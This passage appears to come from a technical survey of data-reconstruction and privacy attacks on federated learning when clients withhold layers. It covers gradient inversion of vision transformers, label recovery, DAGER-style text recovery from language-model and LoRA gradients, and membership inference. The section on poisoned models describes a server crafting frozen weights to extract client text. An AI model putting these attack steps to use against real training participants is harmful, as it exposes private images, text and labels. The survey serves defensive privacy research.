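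$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\, z^{\top} = Q^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q} + K^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial K} + V^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V}$$

The server knows everything here except $z$. It solves the linear equations, subtracts the position vectors and inverts the patch embedding to get the pixels. The equations normally have a single solution when each vector has at least as many numbers as there are patches. ViT-B/16, a common model, easily meets this condition, with 196 patches and vectors of 768 numbers. The calculation uses nothing above the first attention layer, so withholding the head offers no protection against it.

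The exact method works only for a single image, because a batch adds up the gradients of different images, and only when $z$ enters the attention layer directly. Standard vision transformers normalise $z$ first, so for them Lu and colleagues use a search with an extra term that matches the direction of the position gradient. That search runs the complete model and reads the label from the head, so it could do neither if the client withheld the head. Valadi and colleagues recovered almost nothing from ViT-B/16 with a search, which is consistent with the exact result because ViT-B/16 normalises $z$.

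Lu and colleagues propose either fixing the position vectors in advance or keeping the gradient for those vectors on the client. In ViT-B/16, the second option would withhold about 0.2% of the parameters, and the server would lack the gradient it needs for the exact solution. Withholding a much larger head instead would still give the server that gradient.

### Recovering labels without the head's gradient

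Withholding the head hides the gradient from which most attacks recover the labels, which are sensitive in themselves when they are diagnoses. But Zhang and Chow (2024) showed in *GDBR* that, in systems that encrypt only the head, the gradients of the layer below it can be enough to recover the labels.

1. For each unit in the last shared layer, multiply its weight gradients by its weights and add up the products. The gradient of a weight is the unit's rate times an input, so the total is the unit's rate times its output.
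2. Divide by the unit's typical output, which the server estimates by running its own images through the model. This gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input to the head.
3. Use the head's weights $W$ to convert these into rates for the head's outputs, by the formula $\nabla z = (WW^{\top})^{-1} W\, \nabla x$, where $\nabla x$ holds the rates from step 2.
4. The rate for each class is the average probability that the model gives it minus the share of the batch that belongs to it. Estimate the probability, subtract the rate and multiply by the batch size.

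Suppose that a client trains on 64 digits, the model gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the rate for 3 is $-0.15$. The batch then contains about $64 \times (0.1 + 0.15) = 16$ threes.

Zhang and Chow tested the attack on batches of 64 images from five datasets. They scored it by dividing the number of labels it recovered correctly by the number of labels in either the true or the recovered list, counting repeats. Scores ranged from 81% on MNIST to 95% on ImageNet. When random noise replaced the server's own images, scores were between 80% and 92%, so the server needs hardly any knowledge of the data to recover the labels.

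But step 3 needs the head's weights, and the server has those only at the start of training, before the client updates them without sharing the changes. The test conditions also favoured the attack. Clients sent one gradient in the main tests, the initial head weights were all positive, and the researchers replaced the final pooling layer of their ResNets with a convolution. In their check on 100 classes, the model's probabilities clustered around 0.01, as expected from a model that has not yet learned to tell the classes apart.

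A FedPer client can avoid this attack by drawing its initial head at random instead of using one from the server. This defense isn't available in FedBABU, where the server knows the client's frozen head in every round. The server's estimates of the probabilities might still get worse as the model improves.

Withholding the head also prevents a malicious server from tampering with it. Besides the label attack, *Unveiling the Shadows* (Zhang, 2025) describes a server that alters the weights and biases of the last layer so that only images of a chosen class produce a gradient, then reconstructs those images. If the client uses its own head, the altered values never take effect. Withholding the head doesn't stop a malicious server from inserting thresholds near the input, because the layers that separate the images there are all shared.

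### Withholding the lower layers

When a client withholds the first layer of the digit classifier and trains on one image, the server can recover the second layer's input exactly by dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. It can also read the label from the shared head. So the server learns that the image shows a 3 and gets its 200 features, but not the image itself.

The features alone don't determine the image. Suppose someone rearranges the 784 pixels in a fixed order and rearranges the weights of the secret first layer to match. Every unit in that layer computes the same sum, so the shared layers receive the same features and produce the same gradients, and the server can't tell the real image from the scrambled one using the update. Adding more images doesn't help, because the same rearrangement works for all of them. A convolutional layer rules out most scrambling,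 since its filters depend on which pixels are neighbours, but the server still couldn't tell an image from one with swapped colour channels.

An attacker therefore needs outside knowledge of the withheld layers, and their starting values are an obvious source. If the server sent out those values, it has the exact weights the client used to compute its features at the first step of the first round. LG-FedAvg's CIFAR-10 experiments begin with a long period of FedAvg, so the server also has the full feature extractor as it was when the clients stopped sending it.

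### The first-layer argument

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, argue that hiding the first layer blocks the standard reconstruction attacks. They studied networks with some layers encrypted, so that neither the server nor any single client could read them. A search has to know how the loss changes with the pixels. With $l_1$ for the first layer's output and $x$ for the image, the chain rule gives

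$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial l_1}\,\frac{\partial l_1}{\partial x}$$

The last factor depends on the first layer's parameters, so without them the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixels. Mazzone and colleagues apply this argument to three attacks. The first adjusts an input until a trained model confidently assigns it to a chosen class, the second trains a generator to produce such inputs, and the third is the gradient-matching search of Zhu and colleagues.

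They thought the argument was strong enough that these three attacks needed no experiment. They declined to claim that hiding the first layer stops reconstruction in general, and left attacks that get around it to future work.

An attacker can work around a missing layer in at least two ways. One is to substitute another layer and calculate the derivative through that, with results that depend on how close the substitute is to the original. The other is learned inversion, which doesn't need the derivative but does need example gradients from clients whose lower layers resemble the victim's.

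The argument about encrypted layers also applies only partly to withheld layers. No attacker in Mazzone and colleagues' system can read the first layer, but each client in LG-FedAvg has a readable first layer of its own. A hostile client can therefore calculate derivatives down to the pixels through its own lower layers, though these may not resemble the victim's.

When the attacker has the complete model, reconstruction starts to work early in training. Mazzone and colleagues trained a face-recognition network and found that an attack could already produce a good likeness after a few passes through the data. A client that starts withholding its first layer late in training may therefore gain little protection.

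### When the server knows the lower layers

Withholding the feature extractor's gradients isn't enough to prevent reconstruction if the server knows the extractor. *MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma et al., 2025) reconstructs photographs from the gradients of the head alone. It attacks federated transfer learning, in which the server trains a feature extractor on public data, and the clients freeze it and jointly train only a new head.

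Features are hard to invert even when the server knows the extractor, because very different images can have nearly the same features. Dabholkar and colleagues changed each pixel of a photograph by at most 4 steps out of 255, and with ordinary extractors this brought its features very close to those of an unrelated photograph. A search for an image with the right features can therefore end at the wrong picture.

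Their server avoids this by training the extractor so small changes to an image don't alter its prediction. Images with similar features then have to look similar. The server also gives the head a first layer of 512 units and trains it so each unit is active for few images, which makes it easier to recover the features by division. For each set of features, the server then searches for an image that produces them.

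The next table gives the quality of the results for batches of eight ImageNet photographs. All four attacks received only the head's gradient.

| Attack | VGG-11 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' search | 7.2 dB | 6.1 dB | 5.2 dB |
| Geiping and colleagues' search | 11.2 dB | 10.2 dB | 10.8 dB |
| Pan and colleagues, from features | 11.6 dB | 11.2 dB | 10.3 dB |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | 24.0 dB | 19.3 dB | 18.8 dB |

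Batch size affects the share of images the attack recovers, but not their quality. The server extracted the features of about 80% of the images in batches of eight and 26% to 37% in batches of 512, which is still more than 130 images from one update. With extractors trained on ImageNet, the attack also worked on photographs of celebrities' faces, at 20 to 29 dB.

The server must plan the attack before training starts and have a large public dataset resembling the clients' data. The specially trained extractors were also less accurate, which might make a careful client suspicious. The ResNet-50 classified 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against about 76% for an ordinary one. But the extractors' weights passed a check for unnaturally regular values that had caught inserted threshold layers.

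Pan and colleagues' results in the table come from ordinary extractors that the server also knew, so knowing an extractor isn't enough by itself for a search to succeed. An attacker with suitable images can do better by training a network to turn features back into images. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) uses this attack when one participant sends raw features to another. The attack produces faithful copies of the private images, although the attacker can only run images through the extractor and can't see its parameters. The attacker's own images came from the same kind of data as the victim's.

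An LG-FedAvg server can't run images through a client's lower layers, so neither attack applies directly. Both would apply to a system that freezes its lower layers at values the server knows, even though clients in either system send updates for only the upper layers.

### Tests with a secret feature extractor

*FedCG* (2021) describes the most direct test of the LG-FedAvg layout. The server knows the shared classifier and a client's gradient for it, but not the client's extractor, so it substitutes a randomly initialised extractor and searches for an image that gives the same classifier gradient. In FedCG itself, clients also share a generator, a small network that produces artificial features, to pass on some of what their extractors have learned. The attack on FedCG also uses this generator, by making the substitute extractor's features statistically similar to the generator's.

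*FedFG* (2026), which introduces a later method of the same kind, tests LG-FedAvg and FedCG against the searches of Zhu and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues. The reconstructions were close to noise and scored lower than those from the other methods in the comparison, except FedFG, whose reconstructions were the poorest. The paper's explanation is that an attacker can learn from a shared generator which features are plausible, and that FedCG's generator produces a narrower range of them. LG-FedAvg shares no generator, so its server would not have that information.

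These results support the first-layer argument, but only against a weak attack, because a random extractor is the least informative substitute a server could choose. A server could instead train a substitute on public images while keeping the client's shared head fixed, so that the substitute learns to produce features the head can use. It could also start from the extractor's initial values if it had sent them out. The scrambling example suggests that such a server might recover the class and general appearance of an image without its details, but this has not been measured.

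There is even less evidence about FedPer and FedRep, which withhold the head, because these tests concern a withheld extractor. The exact attacks on shared input layers show that withholding the head can't protect every network. But they provide little evidence about the ordinary convolutional classifiers that people usually train with FedPer, particularly after several local passes through the data.

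### Partial sharing that changes from round to round

Some systems withhold part of each update without keeping any layer permanently secret. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an early attack on the kind of partial sharing that Shokri and Shmatikov had proposed. The attacker is another client instead of the server.

In one example, the victim has pictures of Alice, and the attacker wants to know what she looks like. The attacker trains a generator to make images that the current common model classifies as Alice, then adds these images to its own training data with the false label Eve. To tell Alice from Eve, the victim's model has to learn finer details of Alice's face, and these reach the attacker through the common model. The generator improves over successive rounds.

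Hitaj and colleagues argued that sending fewer parameters wouldn't help, because the attack works as long as the participants' models learn to recognise the class. The attack produces a typical member of the class, not a particular training image, so it exposes a great deal if all the images in a class show one person, but much less if the class is "horse".

Permanently withholding layers creates a different obstacle, which Hitaj and colleagues didn't examine. In the system they attacked, every participant ends up with a full model that recognises Alice. A hostile FedPer client has its own head, and without pictures of Alice, that head has no output trained to recognise her. A hostile LG-FedAvg client receives a shared head that recognises Alice and can attach its own lower layers to run the attack. The quality of the reconstruction would depend on whether those layers produce the same features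 as the victim's for the same face.

*Closing the Loophole*, by Na, Hong and colleagues, presents Fragmented Federated Learning, in which the client, rather than the designer, chooses which layers to send. The client compares each layer's gradient with the latest change in the global model and sends the gradients that point in the most similar direction, on the reasoning that a typical gradient contains less private information.

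Na and colleagues attacked the method with Geiping and colleagues' search. Reconstructions became worse as clients sent fewer layers, with blank patches rather than overall noise. At or below 40% of the layers, the method resisted the attack better than differential privacy or gradient compression at the settings they tried. Accuracy suffered at the same point, as these CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet show:

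| Share of layers sent | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters sent | 4% | 7% | 34% | 58% | 100% |
| Accuracy, most typical layers | 78.2% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy, random layers | 83.2% | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% |

Na and colleagues recommend sending 60% of the layers, which reduced accuracy by about two percentage points on average over four tests. Sending 40% led to an average reduction of 4.7 points. The setting that protected the images best was not the one that best preserved accuracy.

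The server in this method knows the parameters of every layer, including those whose gradients a client withholds, so it can run the whole model and match only the gradients it receives. Fan and colleagues' FedLeak search, which needs only the largest gradient entries, might therefore succeed where the older search failed.

### A lower limit on the reconstruction error

In *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange*, Sha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how much protection a partial message gives. Their system has no server. Each participant sends its neighbours a random selection of its model's parameters, and the recipients fill in the missing ones with their own values.

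They treat the attack as a problem of recovering data from incomplete, noisy measurements. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how strongly each entry of a full message responds to each number in the private data, and let $D$ keep only the entries that the participant sends. The fraction of information exposed is

$$\rho = \frac{\|DJ\|_F^2}{\|J\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The expected reconstruction error is then at least of the order of

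$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{\rho M}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of unknown data values, $M$ is the amount of information in a full message, and $\sigma$ is the size of the uncertainty in what the attacker observes. With a full message, $\rho$ is 1, so partial exchange raises this floor by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. A participant who sends a random quarter of the parameters exposes about a quarter of the information on average, which doubles the floor. Raising it tenfold would require exposing only 1% of the information.

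The result assumes a passive attacker who knows the model and the training settings but sees only the selected entries. It also assumes that messages vary smoothly with the data. Sha and colleagues take the lower bound for a full message from earlier work on noisy gradients and derive only the effect of sending less. Their formula applies to entries chosen at random, but a client that withholds layers hides the same entries every time. In that case $\rho$ depends on how sensitive the withheld entries are to the data, so the share of parameters withheld is a poor guide to $\rho$.

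The floor is also proportional to $\sigma$, so it is zero if the attacker observes exact values ($\sigma = 0$), no matter how little the client sends. In the digit classifier, for example, a client that trains on one image and sends the gradient for only one active first-layer unit reveals 785 of 199,210 entries, or 0.4%. The server can recover the whole image by dividing the 784 weight gradients by the bias gradient.

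## Partial updates from language models and adapters

Language models can leak a client's text from a similarly small part of an update. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a common test model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The server has this list, so it can check which tokens fit the gradient, an advantage it lacks with images.

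### The embedding table

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Only the rows for tokens in a client's text get nonzero gradients, so the server can see which tokens the text contains, as in McMahan and colleagues' footnote. For a batch, the server gets the tokens of all the sentences together, without their order.

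Many language models reuse the token embedding table at the output to score possible next words. When a client trains such a model on next-word prediction, every row of the table gets some gradient, because the model gives every token some probability. To find which tokens appeared in the client's text, the server then has to compare the sizes of the row gradients instead of checking which ones are zero.

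A client can stop this leak by freezing or withholding the table. The stronger attacks don't need its gradient.

### Testing tokens against the first attention layer

In a transformer's first attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of query weights, $W^Q$. The vector is the token's embedding, usually with a position vector added. If the rows of $Z$ are the vectors of all the tokens in a batch and $Q = ZW^Q$, the gradient is

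$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^Q} = Z^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q}$$

Each column of this gradient mixes the client's token vectors in unknown proportions, so the server can't recover them by simple division. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the server can recover the tokens without separating the mixture.

Suppose each token's vector has three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with vectors $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. The server might receive the gradient columns $(0.5, -0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.1, 0.3, 0.5)$. In both columns, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, as it does in every weighted sum of the two token vectors. The server checks every token in the vocabulary against this rule. The client's two tokens pass, and a token with the vector $(1, 1, 0)$ fails.

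In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the blends fill a subspace of that space. The server measures how far each candidate vector lies from the subspace, and a wrong token has practically no chance of lying in it. The test fails once the batch has as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, because the blends then fill the whole space and every token passes.

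The attack recovers whole sentences as follows.

1. Test every token at every position against the first attention layer's gradient. This leaves a short list of candidates.
2. Run each candidate first token through the first transformer block, and test the result against the gradient of the second attention layer.
3. Extend each surviving beginning by one candidate token, test again, and repeat until no sentence can grow.

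With 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first step cut GPT-2's vocabulary to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second narrowed these to exactly the 32 correct ones. The third step relies on each position depending only on earlier tokens, as in decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama. In encoder models such as BERT, every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

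*DAGER* measures success by ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the recovered and original text, and ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. A perfect score is 100. On GPT-2 with batches of eight sentences, the attack had a ROUGE-1 of 100 on all three main datasets, while LAMP, which searches for text by gradient matching, scored below 9. On BERT, the attack was perfect for single sentences but scored 37 to 74 for batches of eight.

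Larger models leak more text because their vectors are longer. On batches of 128 sentences, the attack scored between 0 and 30 against GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and at least 98 against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096.

Local training gave little protection. After a client made ten passes over 16 sentences (40 steps), the attack still recovered the text with a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4, whereas Fan and colleagues' image attack became much weaker after 12 steps. The text attack still works because the vectors entering the first attention layer hardly change during local training, so the sum of 40 gradients is still a blend of the same vectors. The vectors entering the second layer change as the first block trains, and a learning rate five times as high reduced the score to 84.2.

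The attack in *DAGER* uses the gradients of two matrices, which hold less than 1% of GPT-2's parameters. It needs neither the label nor the head, so withholding the head doesn't prevent it. Withholding the embedding table and the first blocks should work better. The higher layers' gradients would still contain combinations of the client's vectors, but the server couldn't calculate the candidate vectors to test against them. If the clients are fine-tuning a public model, however, the server knows the initial values of the withheld layers, and fine-tuning may not change them much. *DAGER* doesn't test that case, but its results after 40 local steps suggest that the attack tolerates small changes in the weights.

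### Matching the gradient of one module

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, used an ordinary gradient-matching search to study which parts of a transformer leak text. They modified LAMP so that it compares the dummy and real gradients only for chosen parts of the model. A language model then puts the recovered words in a likely order.

The main target was BERT-base, which has 109 million parameters and 12 transformer layers. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two larger feed-forward matrices. The experiments used three datasets. CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, while SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain film review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The next table gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for clients that train on one sentence. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both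 texts contain in the same order.

| Gradients the attacker uses | Share of parameters | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 89.9 / 58.0 / 80.0 | 92.6 / 74.5 / 85.6 | 59.2 / 10.3 / 34.6 |
| All transformer layers | 77.69% | 87.8 / 54.2 / 80.4 | 94.9 / 77.4 / 87.1 | 61.6 / 6.4 / 35.9 |
| First layer | 6.47% | 67.0 / 17.9 / 58.7 | 85.8 / 71.7 / 82.1 | 52.5 / 6.2 / 34.8 |
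| First layer, query | 0.54% | 79.9 / 26.6 / 65.0 | 84.3 / 58.0 / 79.7 | 53.4 / 7.3 / 36.7 |
| First layer, key | 0.54% | 81.8 / 25.1 / 66.0 | 91.4 / 74.9 / 86.2 | 59.8 / 11.0 / 37.8 |
| First layer, value | 0.54% | 66.9 / 13.1 / 57.3 | 74.7 / 43.6 / 71.1 | 49.4 / 6.5 / 29.9 |
| First layer, attention output | 0.54% | 66.4 / 18.3 / 57.0 | 76.0 / 52.5 / 73.9 | 36.6 / 3.3 / 25.5 |
| First layer, first feed-forward matrix | 2.15% | 59.2 / 15.9 / 54.0 | 68.1 / 42.5 / 66.9 | 41.8 / 7.8 / 30.2 |
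| First layer, second feed-forward matrix | 2.15% | 71.7 / 18.0 / 58.4 | 83.9 / 64.8 / 80.6 | 46.2 / 5.1 / 29.6 |

Middle layers leaked more than the first. On CoLA, any single layer from the sixth to the ninth gave results comparable to the full gradient. Four matrices, including the key matrices of the fourth and eighth layers, each did the same on their own with only 0.54% of the parameters. The attack recovered "harriet alternated folk songs and pop songs together" word for word from the ninth layer alone, but got one word wrong with the full gradient.

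The key matrix of the first layer often gave better results than the whole layer, although the layer's gradient includes that matrix and so contains at least as much information. The scores therefore depend on how easily the search finds a good solution as well as on how much each module reveals. Each score is also an average over only ten batches, so differences of a few points mean little.

Larger batches weakened the attack. With four sentences per batch, ROUGE-1 for the first layer fell to 43.2 on CoLA and 43.3 on SST-2, and ROUGE-2 fell below 5 on both. Using the full gradient raised ROUGE-1 to 50.3 and 63.9, but the attack still failed to recover most word pairs.

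Li and colleagues' attacker sees only part of the gradient but knows all of the model's weights, which it needs to calculate the dummy gradient. This fits a system that freezes layers or sends a different selection of layers each round. When clients withhold layers, as in FedPer or LG-FedAvg, the server doesn't have those layers' weights, so the results don't show that these clients would leak as much.

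### Noise and partial gradients

Li and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which limits the length of each gradient and adds random noise. They set the limit to 1 and varied the noise. A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means a stronger privacy guarantee. The table shows ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on single sentences from SST-2, then two measures of BERT's performance after two passes of training with the same noise.

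| | Noise 0.01 (ε = 2×10⁸) | Noise 0.1 (ε = 575) | Noise 0.3 (ε = 9.4) | Noise 0.5 (ε = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gradients | 80.6 / 39.0 | 79.5 / 46.3 | 76.8 / 38.4 | 75.0 / 34.6 |
| All transformer layers | 78.3 / 40.3 | 75.7 / 38.7 | 77.6 / 36.6 | 75.9 / 50.2 |
| First layer | 64.2 / 31.3 | 69.7 / 31.4 | 64.9 / 30.0 | 67.7 / 32.7 |
| First layer, query | 69.8 / 35.8 | 69.3 / 17.6 | 68.0 / 16.0 | 71.1 / 19.5 |
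| First layer, attention output | 52.0 / 10.5 | 52.6 / 12.7 | 49.0 / 1.8 | 46.1 / 12.8 |
| First layer, first feed-forward matrix | 54.2 / 12.4 | 57.1 / 9.0 | 57.4 / 9.5 | 57.9 / 8.2 |
| First layer, second feed-forward matrix | 64.3 / 24.8 | 58.3 / 19.9 | 54.7 / 23.2 | 58.7 / 23.3 |
| Model's F1 score | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.675 |
| Model's Matthews correlation | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.285 | 0 |

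At a noise level that made the model useless, the attacker still recovered about three quarters of the words from the full gradient. A Matthews correlation of 0 means that the predictions have no relation to the true labels. When 51% of reviews are positive, a model can reach an F1 score of 0.675 by labeling every review positive.

The flat scores are hard to explain, though. Noise of 0.5 on each of the query matrix's 589,824 entries would have a total length of about 384, while the gradient's length can't exceed 1. One would expect the attack to perform much worse at the strongest noise setting than at the weakest.

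*DAGER*'s own noise test found the opposite. On GPT-2 with single sentences, noise of 0.00001 reduced ROUGE-1 to 74.0, and noise of 0.0005 reduced it to 5.6. The model's accuracy fell from over 87% to below 80% only when the noise reached 0.001. The two noise scales aren't directly comparable, since this experiment didn't limit the gradient's length. But the result makes sense because *DAGER* relies on a subspace test, and noise makes the gradient columns fill the whole space. Noise may stop exact attacks more easily than searches, which need only an approximate match.

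### Attacks on adapters and LoRA

Clients that fine-tune a frozen pretrained model usually train LoRA matrices or adapters. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, $BA$, to a frozen matrix $W$. The width of the narrow matrices is called the rank. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 4, the client trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. An adapter is a pair of small layers inserted into a transformer block, with an activation function between them. In both cases, the server has every frozen value and receives gradients for the trained modules.

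Guo and colleagues found that such training can still expose low-resolution images. For text, *DAGER* applies to LoRA directly, but the batch must have fewer tokens than the LoRA rank, because the rank limits the dimension of the subspace it uses. Three papers from 2026 try to overcome this or related limits. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu) attacks text with a passive server, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues) reconstructs images from LoRA updates, and *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler) uses a malicious server. PEFTLeak, an earlier attack on adapters (Sami and others, CVPR 2025), also uses a malicious server.

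| Attack | What the server sees | What it must control | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | LoRA gradients from the first two attention layers | Nothing | Nearly all the text, if the batch has fewer tokens than the LoRA rank |
| Meerza and colleagues | LoRA or adapter gradients | Nothing | Text, including its order |
| Badiya and colleagues | Gradients of LoRA matrices, head and added position vectors | The model's architecture | Images, mainly from small batches |
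| PEFTLeak | Adapter gradients | The pretrained model and the adapters | Tokens or image patches |
| Sami and colleagues | LoRA gradients | The pretrained model, LoRA matrices and head | Nearly exact short texts, and images |

### Passive attacks on LoRA

The limit on rank matters in practice because, as Sami and colleagues point out, ranks usually lie between 1 and 64. *DAGER* scored about 95 on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but at a rank of 256. In Sami and colleagues' comparison on sequences of 16 tokens, it did much worse at ranks below 16. LoRA also normally starts with one of its matrices at zero, so the other's gradient is zero at first. *DAGER* therefore tested the attack after three passes of training.

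Meerza and colleagues use the subspace to guide a search instead of testing every token. A narrow module leaves many directions in which a guess can change without affecting the gradient, so the search penalizes movement in those directions. The server then fills the positions one at a time, picking the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the gradient for the whole text. They tested the attack on encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models with two federated fine-tuning methods, and report that it consistently beat seven earlier attacks.

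### Adding position vectors to a vision transformer

A LoRA update from a vision transformer contains little information about where each image patch belongs. The position vectors are frozen, so the client doesn't send their gradient, which Lu and colleagues' attack on vision transformers relied on. Badiya and colleagues found that searching for images that match the LoRA gradients often recovers the right patches but puts them in the wrong places, since many arrangements produce almost the same gradient.

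Before training starts, their server solves this by adding trainable position vectors to every transformer block except the first, which already receives position information. The client then sends gradients for these vectors in every round. The server builds on Jeon and colleagues' attack, using a generator to search for an image whose position and LoRA gradients match those the client sent.

In tests with single images and one training step, reconstruction quality rose from 15.8 to 25.9 dB on CIFAR-10, from 11.7 to 19.5 dB on celebrity photographs, and from 9.0 to 20.8 dB on car photographs. The gain on CIFAR-10 was still more than 10 dB at rank 16, so choosing a smaller rank didn't remove the risk. The added vectors raised quality from 12.1 to 21.0 dB for batches of four, but helped much less for batches of 16 or 32. When clients held 16 images and took two to eight local steps, the attack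 reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and adds no hidden parameters. But a server that chose this architecture to extract data would be malicious in the sense used here. A client would have trouble proving this, since the extra vectors increase computation by only 0.016% and Badiya and colleagues argue that they improve the model. A client could withhold the position vectors' gradients, as Lu and colleagues proposed for ordinary vision transformers. The attack also assumes that the server knows the labels, because a server can usually read them from the head's gradient, and it runs the model through to the head. Withholding the head would make it harder to learn the labels and to run the model that far.

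### Poisoned models

PEFTLeak works much like the attack that inserts a layer of thresholds. The server designs the frozen model so that token or patch vectors reach the adapter undistorted, and sets the adapter's weights and biases so that no two vectors activate the same units. It can then recover the vectors by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. LoRA modules usually have no activation function after them, so this approach doesn't transfer to them.

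Sami and colleagues use the frozen model itself to separate the tokens:

1. The server changes the position vectors so that each position has very large values, around 100 and −100, in its own pair of entries. Ordinary word embeddings stay between −1 and 1.
2. It sets the frozen blocks to pass every token vector on unchanged, except the last block, which averages them.
3. It sets one LoRA matrix to zero and chooses the other so that each column of the zero matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. The large values give one chosen position far more weight than the rest.
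4. It sets the head so that the model is certain of one class, which tells the server the size of the error in advance.
5. When the gradient arrives, the server divides each column by a known constant, subtracts the position vector and looks up the word.

If the client's text belongs to the class in step 4, the error and the gradient are zero, so the server tries a different class in the next round.

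The server can recover four tokens from a LoRA matrix of rank 4, and it can target different positions in different blocks. With four blocks, it recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from three of the four models tested, and with a ROUGE-L of 0.91 to 0.94 (out of 1) from the fourth, BERT-large. In batches, each column gives the average of several words, which the server compares with the vocabulary. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight and between 42% and 52% from batches of 64. The attack also works on images, which have no vocabulary to search.

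The poisoned model is useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that this may not matter, because the attack needs only one round and phones train in the background. But a client that fine-tunes a well-known public model could compare the weights it receives with the published ones. In a test by Badiya and colleagues, PEFTLeak stopped working over a full run of federated training because training changed the poisoned weights. The model's accuracy also fell to zero.

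A client that kept its own head would override step 4. The server's head gives weight only to entries that keep the tokens separate, while an ordinary head would mix them again. This would disrupt the published attack, though a server might find another design.

### Freezing the attention layers

*AEGIS* (2026) proposes a defence that withholds information from the server by freezing layers and adding noise selectively. It identifies three sources that an exact attack can use: the attention gradients, the rows of the embedding gradient, and the gradient of the first feed-forward matrix in each block. The paper argues that protecting only one or two of these is pointless because an attacker can use an unprotected one.

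The client freezes all the attention matrices, so they have no gradient to leak. It adds noise to the embedding gradient until the rows for absent tokens look like the others, and to the first feed-forward matrix to hide the subspace. It also trains on the altered gradient, so the clean gradient never affects the update. Across 11 language models and six datasets, the attacks' ROUGE-1 scores fell from at least 0.87 to 0.005 or less. The models predicted test text at least as well as undefended ones.

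These results are much better than those Li and colleagues got by adding noise everywhere, but there is a possible gap because the second feed-forward matrix in each block stays trainable and gets no added noise. Li and colleagues recovered between 46% and 84% of words from that matrix in the first layer alone. *AEGIS* also reports near-zero scores against searches of this kind, but it tested batches of eight sequences, and Li and colleagues' attack was already much weaker with four. In principle, a server could also run the subspace test on this matrix, because it can calculate the matrix's input for any candidate text.

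The papers also describe the DAGER attack differently. *AEGIS* reports that the attack uses the embedding gradient and still works under noise of 0.1, but in *DAGER* the attack doesn't use that gradient and fails at far lower noise. The two papers may have tested different versions of the attack.

### Text that other clients can extract

Under plain FedAvg, a client doesn't see other clients' gradients, but it can query the shared model. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues showed that a hostile client can use such queries to extract other clients' phone numbers, passwords and similar text. The client saves copies of the model from intermediate rounds, which can leak more than the final model because later training makes the model forget. It then gives the model the start of a sensitive sequence and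 checks whether the model completes it. This attack reconstructed up to 63% of the sensitive data, and up to 71% when the client also altered its own updates to make the model memorise more.

Training on sensitive text changed the feed-forward matrices in the last few transformer blocks the most. Withholding those blocks might therefore hinder an attacking client, because it would have to use its own last blocks, which never trained on the victim's text. Li and colleagues found that the middle layers leak the most to a server, so the best layers to withhold may depend on whether the attacker is the server or another client.

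## Inferring membership and personal attributes

An attacker who can't reconstruct a client's data may still learn something sensitive from its update. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with cancer, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer. A fitness app doesn't need its users' gender or weight to recognise walking and running, but the updates users send may reveal both.

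### Training a classifier to spot members

Membership inference works because models behave differently on records they have trained on. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, turned this difference into an attack:

1. Collect some records that were in the training data and some that were not.
2. Run each record through the model and calculate the loss, every layer's output and every layer's gradient.
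3. Train a second network, the attack classifier, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the record in question. The classifier turns them into a probability that the record was a member.

The gradient is the most useful input. Training pushes the loss on each training record towards its minimum, which shrinks that record's gradient, but it does not directly do this for records the model has never seen. Suppose the digit classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 for an 8 in its training data and 0.80 for a similar but unseen 8. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output for 8 is −0.01 for the first image and −0.20 for the second, so the matching row of the head's gradient is about 20 times as large for the unseen image.

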